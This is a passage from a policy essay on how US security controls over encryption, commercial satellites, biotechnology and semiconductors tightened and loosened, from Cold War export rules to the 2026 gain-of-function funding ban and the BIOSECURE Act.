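The substantial changes began in September 1998, when the administration let companies export strong encryption to their foreign subsidiaries and raised the permitted key lengths. In January 2000 it let companies export most retail encryption products, whatever their key length, after a single government review. It also loosened the rules on publicly available source code.

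Business pressure probably mattered most. Academic research made everything else possible, but it had been public for more than twenty years, so it cannot explain why the controls ended when they did. PGP embarrassed the government but did not provide the built-in encryption that most people needed. The 1996 report gave critics credible support, but the final rules went well beyond its advice. The timing fits the Bernstein case better, because the White House announced the 2000 rules four months after the appeals court's decision. But the 1998 relaxation came before that decision, and if the government had worried only about losing in court, it could have freed source code and kept requiring licenses for finished products. It freed the products too, as companies had been asking. The Bernstein case seems a better explanation for the looser rules on source code.

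Companies also had a security argument, because weak encryption exposed American banks and businesses to foreign spies and criminals. Within a few years, the NSA was publicly promoting strong commercial encryption products. The controls were given up partly because of commercial pressure and partly because some of the security establishment changed its mind about which policy made the country safer.

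### What the weak ciphers cost later

The 40-bit era left a flaw in the internet that remained 15 years after the rules ended. Designers of the protocol that secures web connections included "export-grade" options so that an American server could connect to a foreigner's weakened browser. Many servers still supported these options in 2015, when researchers disclosed two attacks that exploited them.

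In the first attack, FREAK, the attacker intercepted the opening messages between a browser and a website and altered the browser's request to ask for export-grade encryption. Faulty browsers accepted the weak key that came back, a 512-bit RSA key, the longest allowed under the export rules of 1992. (Public keys have to be much longer than ordinary keys to be equally strong.) By 2015 anyone could break a 512-bit key in a few hours on rented computers for about $100. The second attack, Logjam, downgraded a different way of agreeing on keys. Because many servers relied on the same few published numbers, an attacker could do most of the calculation once and then break individual connections in about a minute.

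The victims included Americans using American websites, the people the controls were supposed to protect. Vermeer adds that export-grade cryptography contributed to weaknesses that researchers found in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard that emergency services use in many countries.

### From export control to access

Encryption is still on the Commerce Department's list, companies must submit certain products for review, and sales to embargoed countries need permission. For most software, these rules mean only paperwork, and the government has not reimposed the old limits. A survey that Leung cites counted 865 encryption products from 55 countries in 2016, including 546 from outside the United States, and found no difference in advertised strength between American and foreign ones. The loosening of encryption controls is good evidence against the claim that security treatment never recedes.

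Officials still wanted access to encrypted messages, and some pursued it in secret. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents describing Bullrun, the agency's programme to defeat commonly used encryption. As part of this, the NSA had worked to weaken public standards. The most suspected standard was Dual EC, a government-approved method of generating the random numbers that programs use to make keys. Two Microsoft researchers had shown in 2007 that whoever chose its constants might be able to predict its output and so work out the keys. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default generator in one of RSA's products.

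To some extent, then, security control had only changed form. But secret weaknesses gave the agency much less control than the old limits had, because companies could remove the weaknesses once they were known. After the leaks, Apple and Google began encrypting phones by default, and WhatsApp began encrypting messages so that only the sender and recipient could read them. The Obama administration considered legislation to guarantee government access but decided against it in October 2015.

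Two months later a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI could not unlock an iPhone that one of them had used. In February 2016 a court ordered Apple to help. Apple objected that this meant writing software that would endanger every iPhone owner. The FBI withdrew in March after finding another way into the phone, so the courts never settled whether the government could compel such help. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI had not fully used its own technical resources before going to court.

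This demand, which police call lawful access, differs from the export controls. The controls were meant to keep a technology from foreign adversaries, whereas lawful access concerns suspects who already have it, most of them at home. Its supporters usually cite crime as well as national security, so it is partly a matter of ordinary law enforcement. The two policies also overlapped. Officials sought access through Clipper seven years before the export controls ended, and they were prepared to relax the controls in exchange for it. Once the controls ended, the government no longer had that to offer.

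Other governments have since pressed harder than the American one. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into cloud backups protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting under which Apple has no key. According to press reports, the order covered users anywhere in the world. Apple stopped offering the setting to British customers in February and challenged the order before a tribunal. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but by October newspapers were reporting a new order limited to British users. In June 2025 the European Commission published a plan for police access to data and scheduled a "technology roadmap" on encryption for 2026.

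Gabbard had objected that the British order would expose Americans' private data. American agencies had also become more cautious about built-in access. In 2024 they discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into U.S. phone companies, including systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. That December the government's cybersecurity agency advised senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, the kind that police find hardest to read.

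## Satellites: controls tightened after a scandal and loosened after lost sales

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957 on a modified intercontinental nuclear missile, and both superpowers were soon using satellites to spy on each other. Despite this military origin, the superpowers cooperated in space during the Cold War, and between 1996 and 2014 the United States loosened its export rules for commercial satellites, tightened them and loosened them again. Leung's suggestion about defence-born technologies would lead us to expect tight and lasting control instead.

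### Cooperation that held back the rockets

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit and forbids military bases on the Moon. It does not restrict the military uses of space that mattered most at the time. Missiles may still pass through space, and states may orbit spy satellites and even conventional weapons. The treaty was easier to agree because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had to give up anything it relied on. It also requires governments to authorise and supervise their companies' activities in space, so some state control of commercial satellites would exist even without security fears.

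In 1964 the United States and a group of mostly allied countries founded INTELSAT, a more ambitious project, to run a worldwide network of communications satellites. Members shared the costs and profits, and voted in proportion to their stakes. Comsat, an American company set up under an act of Congress, managed the network and at first held about 60 per cent of the votes. American and British engineers taught other members in great detail how to build and run ground stations. By 1979 even the Soviet Union and Cuba had stations that used the network.

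The United States kept control of the rockets, because a rocket that can lift a satellite can be adapted to carry a warhead. Until 1983 every INTELSAT satellite was launched from Florida, so a country could make calls by satellite without learning to launch one. When France and West Germany asked for an American rocket to launch their own communications satellites, Washington agreed only on the condition that the satellites would not compete commercially with INTELSAT. This helped persuade France to lead the development of Ariane, a European rocket that first flew in 1979 and later took much of the commercial launch market.

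In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz, and the crews visited each other's ships. Engineers had spent three years solving two main problems. The ships' docking mechanisms did not fit together, and Apollo's cabin held pure oxygen at about a third of normal pressure, while Soyuz carried ordinary air. The engineers designed a new docking mechanism that let either ship take the active role, and each country built its own half to common dimensions. The Americans also added an airlock, and the Soviets lowered the pressure in Soyuz.

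Each side had to disclose how the connecting parts fit together and worked, and the two had to agree on radio and emergency procedures. Neither had to reveal how its rocket engines or guidance systems worked, and each launched and controlled its own ship. That separation was much harder to keep when American companies began launching their satellites on Chinese rockets.

### The Chinese launches and the Cox inquiry

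The Reagan administration approved launches of American satellites on Chinese rockets in 1988. According to *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), American rockets were in short supply because the government had expected the space shuttle to replace them, and an American launch cost two to four times as much as a Chinese or Russian one. The danger was that China's Long March rockets were closely related to its missiles. Most of them used the same booster as an intercontinental missile aimed at the United States, according to *China*, a chronology written for Congress (Kan, 2003). Satellite makers had a strong motive to help the Chinese fix their rockets because a failed launch destroyed the satellite.

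In 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial communications satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list, much as it did with encryption that December. The case that later led to the reversal of the satellite decision had already happened when the move was made.

On 15 February 1996 a Long March rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite made by the American company Loral, tipped over at launch. It hit a hillside 22 seconds later and destroyed a village. Chinese officials reported six deaths, but other accounts put the number at about 100. Insurers demanded that outside experts review China's explanation of the crash, and the Chinese launch company asked a Loral executive to lead the review.

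According to *Satellite Launches in the PRC*, a report by a select committee of the United States House of Representatives, Chinese engineers had blamed a broken wire in one frame of the guidance unit, which measures the rocket's orientation. The reviewers saw that this did not fit all the data the rocket had transmitted, and they named two other possible locations for the fault. The Chinese engineers tested all three possibilities and traced the fault to an amplifier in a different frame. Loral had faxed the reviewers' report to China without a licence for the work, and a Defense Department analyst found out from a trade newspaper.

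The public learned of the affair in April 1998, when the *New York Times* reported a criminal investigation. In June the House voted 409 to 10 to create the select committee, led by the Republican Christopher Cox. In October Clinton signed a defence law that returned satellites to the munitions list from March 1999, though he strongly opposed that part. The committee approved its classified report only at the end of December, so the inquiry cannot have caused the change, although it made the change harder to undo.

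Giving satellites back to the State Department was an odd remedy for the Loral case, because the State Department had itself licensed the export of Intelsat 708. Critics of the Commerce Department had a better example in the Hughes case. After another Chinese rocket exploded in January 1995, a single Commerce official, without consulting the State or Defense Departments, let the satellite's maker, Hughes, send China an analysis of the accident. Kan also describes three launches in 1995 and 1996 that the Defense Department did not monitor, because monitoring depended on a State Department licence.

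The advice probably made Chinese rockets more reliable. China had lost American-built satellites in 1992, 1995 and 1996, but from October 1996 to the end of 2002 it reported 27 successful launches in a row, though better Chinese quality control could explain some of that run. There is weaker evidence that the advice improved China's missiles. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no sign of American technology in the long-range missiles China had deployed, but thought the information could improve later ones. Johnston and colleagues doubted that the guidance repair would suit a mobile missile, which operates under different conditions. They thought the Chinese had more to gain from watching Western engineers investigate a fault rigorously. Those diagnostic methods were also the main concern of a 1998 government review.

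Some of the other allegations were not borne out. Spratt, a Democratic member of the committee, writes in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that a rumour that American encryption from the crashed satellite had been compromised proved unfounded. The Arms Control Association reported that he and his colleague Norman Dicks criticised the committee's reliance on worst cases. The Justice Department dropped its investigations of Loral and Hughes without bringing charges. By 2003, however, four companies had agreed to civil settlements totalling $65 million over their dealings with China.

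### Lost sales and "ITAR-free" satellites

The munitions list covered every commercial satellite, not just those launched in China, and any part that a company had modified for a satellite. A European manufacturer that used an American part needed American permission to sell the finished satellite to a third country. Foreign companies responded by designing satellites without American parts. They advertised these satellites as "ITAR-free", after the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which govern the munitions list.

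The Commerce Department surveyed 3,780 organisations for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014). One respondent said customers in allied countries treated it as "the supplier of last choice". Another turned down a Canadian order for magnets because it could not tell whether the rules applied. A third described a foreign competitor that had developed an ITAR-free satellite so that its customers could use Chinese rockets. In that case, a rule meant to keep American technology away from Chinese rockets had helped a foreign company sell satellites.

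| Measure | Who estimated it | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| US share of world satellite manufacturing revenue | Bureau of Industry and Security, 2007 | 63% in 1996–98, 41% in 2002–05 |
| US share of orders for large commercial satellites in high, fixed orbits | Satellite Industry Association, 2001 | 76% (19 orders) in 1997, 45% (13 orders) in 2000 |
| Foreign sales lost to the munitions rules | Bureau of Industry and Security, 2007 | $588 million a year in 2003–06 |
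| Sales opportunities lost to all export controls | Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014 | $988 million to $2 billion in total, 2009–12 |

These figures show that American companies lost ground, but not how much of the loss the controls caused. The industry association's numbers imply a world market of only about 25 satellites in 1997 and 29 in 2000, so a few contracts could change the American share a lot. Kan notes that demand then collapsed, with commercial launches falling from 35 in 2000 to 16 in 2001. That explains lower revenue better than it explains a lower share, since foreign manufacturers faced the same weak market. Supporters of the munitions list pointed to a 2001 government audit, which found that the State and Commerce Departments took about the same time to process licences. But the audit did not address the foreign buyers' other complaint, that they needed new permission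 for every resale.

The estimates of lost sales come from companies that wanted looser rules. The last estimate works out at between $247 million and $500 million a year, and only 35 per cent of the 995 organisations that used the export control system reported any lost sales. Most of those put their losses at under $2 million over four years. European manufacturers would also have improved anyway. Still, companies redesigned satellites and paid more for parts, and many told their American suppliers that they did so because of the export rules. The controls probably caused a substantial part of the decline.

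### Why the security departments wanted looser rules

Congress had taken away the president's power to move satellites off the munitions list, so the executive branch could not relax the rules alone. The Departments of Defense and State made the case for change in their *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012). They had the most reason to defend the controls, yet they concluded that treating ordinary commercial satellites as munitions brought "no noticeable benefit to national security".

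The first argument for loosening the controls was that other countries sold equivalent satellites under lighter rules. Strict controls also led foreign space programmes to avoid American parts, and American officials learned less about the programmes that bought none. Finally, the controls wasted effort on reviewing exports to friendly countries. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 such countries. It approved 95.7 per cent without conditions and refused or returned 0.3 per cent, or about six.

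The departments thought commercial satellites carried some risk, because a country new to space could use one for basic military communications, imaging or jamming. They proposed keeping strict control over spy satellites, powerful imaging satellites and technical help with foreign launches, and licensing the rest through the Commerce Department.

Congress restored the president's authority in a defence law that Barack Obama signed in January 2013. The new rules came out in May 2014, and most took effect that November. They moved communications satellites, less powerful imaging satellites and thousands of types of parts to the Commerce Department's list. Exports still needed a licence by default, but many exports to the 36 friendly countries qualified for an exemption. A foreign company could resell a satellite to most countries without American permission if controlled American parts made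 up less than a quarter of its value.

The government later loosened the controls further. The 2012 draft kept imaging satellites on the munitions list if their telescopes were more than 35 centimetres across, and in 2017 the government raised that limit to 50. In October 2024 the Commerce Department dropped licence requirements for some spacecraft going to Australia, Britain and Canada, and eased the rules on exporting parts to more than 40 countries.

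Like the encryption case, this counts against the claim that security treatment never recedes, because commercial satellites were still militarily useful when the controls loosened. But it fits better than encryption did with the claim that security always comes to dominate. Congress kept satellites on the munitions list for 15 years while American companies complained loudly about the cost, and relented only after the security departments said the policy was not making the country safer.

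### China stays outside

The law that loosened satellite export rules for most countries also tightened them for China. It requires the government to refuse licences for satellites and parts going to China, North Korea or any country on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. Congress had banned satellite exports to China after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, but presidents could waive that ban, and by 1998 they had done so for 20 projects. The allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply to exports to China. A European satellite with even one American connector designed for spacecraft therefore needs a US licence to be exported there, and the United States will normally refuse it.

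The United States considered more than military danger when deciding which countries to exclude, as its treatment of Russia shows. The Departments of Defense and State worried that Russia would divert commercial technology to its armed forces, but they advised against a blanket ban. Russia already had long experience with rockets and missiles, so it had less to learn, and the United States depended on Russian rockets to reach the International Space Station. When the State Department put Russia under an arms embargo in 2021, it made an exception for space cooperation between the two governments.

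China had no such exception. In April 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, named after Frank Wolf, the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee that funded NASA. It bars NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress authorises it, and successive spending laws have renewed it. Later versions also let NASA proceed if it first certifies to Congress that a project carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology and does not involve officials implicated in human rights abuses. The amendment still allows multilateral meetings.

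These gaps have allowed a few contacts. In 2019 NASA used an American lunar orbiter to observe the site where China's Chang'e 4 had landed, and shared the results after notifying Congress. In 2025 China's space agency warned NASA of a possible collision between their satellites and offered to move its own. But that September NASA barred Chinese citizens, even those with American visas, from its buildings and computer networks. China has built its own space station, which has been continuously crewed since 2022. China had approved its human spaceflight programme in 1992, so the Wolf Amendment probably did not cause this, but it removed one possible reason for China to join the International Space Station instead.

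### Commercial satellites at war

Satellites have kept their military role under looser export rules. Armed forces now use commercial networks, and governments remain among the industry's main customers. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukrainian troops came to rely on Starlink, the satellite internet network run by the American company SpaceX, for communications and for controlling drones. The US Space Force began buying a military version, Starshield, in 2023.

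Governments and companies can now control access by cutting off a service, which is faster than refusing to license a satellite. In March 2025 the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images it had been supplying through a government programme. In February 2026 SpaceX worked with the Ukrainian government to block unregistered Starlink terminals, many of which Russian troops were using at the front.

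This kind of control works only on satellites that the United States or its companies run, and China now has its own commercial satellite industry. In 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned Spacety, a Chinese company, for supplying radar images of Ukraine to the Russian mercenary group Wagner. In 2025 the State Department accused another Chinese company, Chang Guang Satellite Technology, of providing images that helped Yemen's Houthi forces target American warships.

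## Biotechnology: early restraint, then security rules after attacks and accidents

The United States began developing biological weapons during the Second World War, before it had a biotechnology industry. By the 1960s it had a research centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a factory in Arkansas and stocks of anthrax and other agents. It gave up these weapons just before scientists learned, in 1973, to splice genes from one species into another. The technique therefore spread through American universities and companies without an offensive weapons programme competing for it, which is partly why Leung could class biotechnology as civilian in origin.

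### The weapons Nixon gave up

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its research to defence, such as vaccines. He asked for nothing from the Soviet Union in return. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The United States also had more self-interested reasons. It already had nuclear weapons to deter attack, and germs act slowly and can infect the side that releases them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who lobbied the White House, argued that biological weapons were cheap, so perfecting them would show poorer countries how to threaten the United States.

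The biological weapons that Nixon gave up were effective. In trials over the Pacific, aircraft had released live agents that infected monkeys on boats many kilometres downwind. But the weapons added little for a country that already had nuclear ones.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types or amounts that peaceful purposes cannot justify, or the means of delivering them as weapons. Because the test depends on purpose, a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, and a drug company may own fermenters that could grow it by the tonne. The ban does not mention research. Members also promise to share equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses as fully as possible.

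The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the countries most likely to be suspected in 1972 had vetoes there. Negotiators worked on an inspection system from 1995 until July 2001, when the United States rejected their draft, arguing that inspections would expose company secrets and defensive research without catching determined cheats.

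### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its own programme. Leading Soviet biologists had persuaded the government that gene splicing could produce better weapons. Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines, eventually employed tens of thousands of people and developed antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and anthrax.

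In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The CIA consulted Meselson, who thought that explanation plausible. In 1992 he led a team to the city and plotted where the victims had been at the time of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip directly downwind of the plant. The defector Vladimir Pasechnik had already described Biopreparat to British intelligence in 1989, and Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Russia agreed to mutual visits, but these broke down before outsiders saw its main military laboratories.

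The Soviet weapons programme is a serious objection to any account of biotechnology as a story of restraint. Military aims dominated the most advanced work in the Soviet Union, as the strong claim predicts, but not in the United States. Both countries had signed the same convention and had access to the same science, so the technology itself cannot have determined the outcome. The convention failed to stop a government that was willing to lie, and for more than a decade nobody outside could prove the lie. But when the programme was exposed, neither the United States nor Britain restarted its own offensive programme. The United States instead paid to dismantle an anthrax factory in Kazakhstan and funded civilian research by former weapons scientists.

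### Asilomar and the grant condition

The scientists who invented gene splicing were worried about accidents. In the early 1970s Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Colleagues objected, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on some experiments, including any that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics.

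About 150 people, most of them biologists and some of them Soviet, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that were stricter for experiments they judged more dangerous. These included physical precautions, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They continued to defer a few experiments, including those with genes from the most dangerous pathogens.

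The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. Institutions must follow them as a condition of NIH funding (NIH, 2026). Companies without NIH grants could ignore them, but most chose to comply. Congress considered making the guidelines law in 1977 but did not. NIH began relaxing them in the late 1970s, as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated. By 1982, patients could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria.

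The organisers of Asilomar deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda, so their rules dealt with safety rather than security. The later loosening of those rules therefore doesn't show whether security controls recede. Critics have also complained that the scientists discussed only dangers they knew how to manage, and so avoided outside regulation. That seems partly right. Asilomar left the government with little authority over private laboratories and no plan for anyone who wanted to cause harm. The guidelines it inspired are still in use, though NIH proposed replacing them in August 2026. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a policy that would cover all biohazards and require less paperwork for low-risk work.

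### After the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at the army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, who took his own life in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific panel later found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the FBI's theory but could not prove it.

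Some security rules existed before the anthrax letters of 2001. From the early 1990s the Australia Group, made up of mostly Western governments, coordinated export licensing for dangerous microbes and for equipment such as large fermenters. After the letters, laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended controls inside American laboratories, with criminal penalties for mishandling "select agents", the pathogens and toxins on a government list. Laboratories had to register their stocks, and staff had to pass an FBI check. Citizens of countries that the United States called sponsors of terrorism could not handle the agents unless they were permanent residents.

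These laws apply to everybody, including private companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* explains that much of the rest of American oversight consists of advice or conditions on federal grants. If the FBI was right that the culprit was an American with authorised access, the nationality rule was poorly suited to the attack that prompted it. Meanwhile, the government's new spending on biodefence gave many more people experience with the same pathogens.

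### The ferret experiments

The select agent laws control who may hold a microbe, but they don't stop anyone from publishing how to make one more dangerous. In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wanted to publish such work. They had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed about 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Fouchier's team had engineered three mutations and then passed the virus from ferret to ferret ten times, until it could spread without direct contact.

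In December 2011 an American advisory board on biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the papers without the methods, because it feared that terrorists or careless laboratories would repeat the work. The request was not binding. Opponents replied that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in birds, and that nobody had a workable way to send the details only to trusted people. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, the board backed full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

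The Dutch government did have legal power. It told Fouchier that European rules on dual-use goods required him to get an export licence before sending his manuscript abroad, and he obtained one under protest. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court annulled that judgment in 2015 on procedural grounds. The courts left it unclear how far a state may license scientific writing, as in the case of Bernstein's encryption program.

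### From review to prohibition

This kind of work is often called gain-of-function research because it gives a microbe new abilities. American policy on it changed repeatedly over the next 14 years.

| Date | Measure | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Review of federally funded dual-use research | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 named agents |
| October 2014 | Pause in funding, until December 2017 | Work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
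| December 2017 | Review before funding | Work expected to create or enhance a potential pandemic pathogen |
| May 2024 | Single policy to replace the earlier reviews | Both kinds of research, with a longer list of agents |
| May 2025 | Executive order by President Trump | Suspension of "dangerous gain-of-function" work; end of funding for research in countries of concern |
| July 2026 | Ban on federal funding | Seven outcomes, with any harmful biological agent |

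Accidents prompted the 2014 pause. That summer a government laboratory may have exposed about 75 of its staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. After 2020, the possibility that COVID-19 had come from a laboratory made the dispute much more partisan. Trump issued his order the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. He gave officials 120 days to write a replacement, but they took more than a year.

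The replacement is the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Its seven forbidden outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or helping it resist treatment, closely follow the list from 2012. The 2012 rules covered only 15 agents and let officials approve such experiments after weighing their benefits. The new policy forbids federal funding for them and covers any microbe or toxin that can do harm, if the experiment could have serious consequences for society. It also rules out reviving extinct pathogens and creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. Work that only might produce a forbidden outcome can still receive federal funding if an independent board finds that it falls outside the ban.

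Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, dislikes the policy's wording and thinks the policy could prove either too loose or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The article also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold and that about half concern tuberculosis, a slow-spreading and treatable disease. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the ban would weaken the country's response to outbreaks (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

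The policy's limits are familiar from Asilomar. It works mainly through grants, and its drafters acknowledge that stopping privately funded work would take a new law. It also does not cover purely computational work, including software that designs new pathogens, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part.

Most of the policy follows risk logic, in which a dangerous virus endangers everybody no matter who makes it, so the government encourages every country to stop such experiments. But the policy follows threat logic when it forbids federal funding for any life sciences research, even harmless experiments, in a country of concern such as China.

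### China and the biotechnology companies

Rivalry with China has brought security rules to companies that sequence genes and manufacture drugs, which pathogen controls had barely affected. American officials worry that China will dominate the industry, cut off medicines or exploit Americans' genetic data. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, reported in April 2025 that China was close to taking the lead. It calls the field the "next battlefield" between the two countries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biotech Eyed as Key National Security Capability in Defense Law* (2026). The commission treated promoting American biotechnology as a large part of security policy, and its most expensive proposal was to spend at least $15 billion on the industry over five years.

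The best-known restriction is the BIOSECURE Act. Early drafts named five companies, including the gene-sequencing firm BGI and WuXi AppTec, which develops and makes drugs for Western firms. The final text, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025 as Section 851 of the annual defence law, names none. According to Baker McKenzie's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law* (2026), federal agencies may not buy equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern", pay for them through grants, or sign contracts with firms that would use such equipment or services to do the contracted work. A drug company can still hire a Chinese manufacturer designated as a company of concern for work unconnected with those contracts.

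The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, decides which companies are of concern. It must include biotechnology companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. It can add others that a foreign adversary controls if they also pose a security risk, for example by giving people's genetic data to that government or collecting such data without consent. BGI is on the Pentagon's list, and Arnold & Porter's *National Security Controls and the Life Sciences Sector* (2026) reports that the Pentagon added WuXi AppTec on 8 June 2026.

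None of this had stopped a purchase by early December 2026. OMB had until 18 December to publish its list, and the prohibitions begin only after officials rewrite federal purchasing rules. Goodwin's *BIOSECURE Update 1260H List Released* (2026) forecasts that for 2027, but the legal deadlines allow a delay until 2028. Many existing contracts are then exempt for five more years. Congress also ensured that a drug would not lose coverage under two public health insurance programmes merely because its maker used a listed supplier. These concessions suggest that commercial and medical interests still had considerable influence.

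Limits on genetic data took effect sooner. Since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has barred most transactions that would give China and certain other countries access to the genomes of more than 100 Americans, with exemptions for some research and drug approvals. That month NIH closed its restricted databases to institutions in China and five other countries. China had already adopted regulations in 2019 that bar foreign organisations from collecting Chinese genetic samples themselves and require official approval for joint research.

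In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed screening or banning some American investments in Chinese biotechnology. Owens and Bettelheim (2026) wrote in *New scrutiny for China biotech deals* that this "officially made biotechnology a national security concern". That is true of investment policy, but dangerous pathogens had been a national security concern for decades. In *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, justified the proposal almost entirely by the need to make medicines in America and stop funding a rival's industry, and did not mention epidemics. A ban on imports from BGI and its affiliates followed within days, but its stated reason was forced labour, so it is weaker evidence that biotechnology was being treated as a security matter.

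### What rivals kept doing together

Risk logic has supported cooperation between enemies, though not always honest cooperation. An American, D. A. Henderson, directed the campaign that eradicated smallpox by 1980, and the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine to it. During the same years, the Soviet military was preparing smallpox as a weapon. Chinese and American scholars helped draft the 2021 Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for biologists, and the Biological Weapons Convention still binds both governments.

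Even as the United States treats biotechnology as a threat, cooperation has survived where it gains more than it fears giving away. In December 2024, Washington and Beijing renewed their 1979 science agreement for five years but limited it to basic research. The Treasury's proposal would leave licensing deals alone (Liu, 2026, *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions*). In these deals, Western companies buy the rights to drugs that Chinese companies invented. But the proposal would affect many deals that involve shares (Barrie, 2026, *US targets Chinese biotech investment, but licensing deals remain exempt*). These include the popular "NewCo" arrangement, in which Western investors set up a new company to develop a Chinese drug and the Chinese inventor keeps a stake.

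## Semiconductors: control through bottlenecks in the supply chain

States can control chip production more easily than encryption software, which volunteers could carry abroad in a printed book. An advanced chip holds tens of billions of microscopic switches, called transistors, on a piece of silicon. A factory for such chips costs tens of billions of dollars and depends on machines that very few companies can build. A state with authority over those companies can influence who gets advanced chips almost anywhere in the world. The United States has used this power against China since 2018. It had treated chips as a security matter twice before and relaxed each time.

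### From missiles to memory chips

American engineers invented the integrated circuit, which puts many components on one chip, in 1958 and 1959. In 1962 the US government bought nearly all of those sold, mainly for missiles and the Apollo spacecraft. By 1968 its share of purchases had fallen below 40 per cent, because prices had collapsed and computer makers were buying far more. The armed forces still needed chips but no longer shaped the industry.

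The next alarm concerned Japan, a military ally. Japanese companies came to dominate memory chips, and in 1986 Japan overtook the United States in total chip sales. That September, Japan agreed to stop its companies selling chips below cost, and a side letter recorded the expectation that foreign firms would win 20 per cent of the Japanese market within five years. In 1987 President Reagan decided that Japan had not complied and put 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods. Defense Department advisers feared that American weapons would come to rely on foreign chips, and the department paid about $100 million a year towards Sematech, a research consortium of 14 American companies. Officials also opposed a bid by Japan's Fujitsu for the chipmaker Fairchild, although Fairchild already had a foreign owner. In 1988 Congress gave the president power to block foreign takeovers on security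 grounds.

The alarm faded within a decade. American companies regained the largest share of world sales in 1993, helped by their lead in microprocessors and by South Korean companies' competition with Japanese ones in memory chips. Sematech stopped taking federal money in 1996. Ding and Dafoe consider chips to have been strategically important continuously since 1980. If they are right, the government relaxed because American industry had recovered, even though chips mattered as much as before.

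Controls on sales to communist countries loosened at about the same time. Since 1950 the United States and its allies had coordinated these controls through a committee called CoCom, in which any member could veto another's sale of listed goods. CoCom closed in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with Russia as a member. Wassenaar members agree on a common list of sensitive goods, but each government makes its own export decisions, and the others cannot veto them.

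The United States also raised its limits on computer exports. In 1995 a company could sell a civilian buyer in China or Russia a computer capable of up to 7,000 million theoretical operations a second without a licence. By January 2002 the limit was 190,000 million, 27 times as high. But if computing speeds double every 18 months, they rise about 18-fold over the same period, so much of the relaxation only kept pace with progress. It is therefore weaker evidence against the claim of irreversibility than the end of the encryption controls. Chipmaking machines mattered more. Congressional auditors reported in 2002 that Chinese chipmakers, once seven to ten years behind American ones, had narrowed the gap to two years or less.

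### How a bottleneck becomes a weapon

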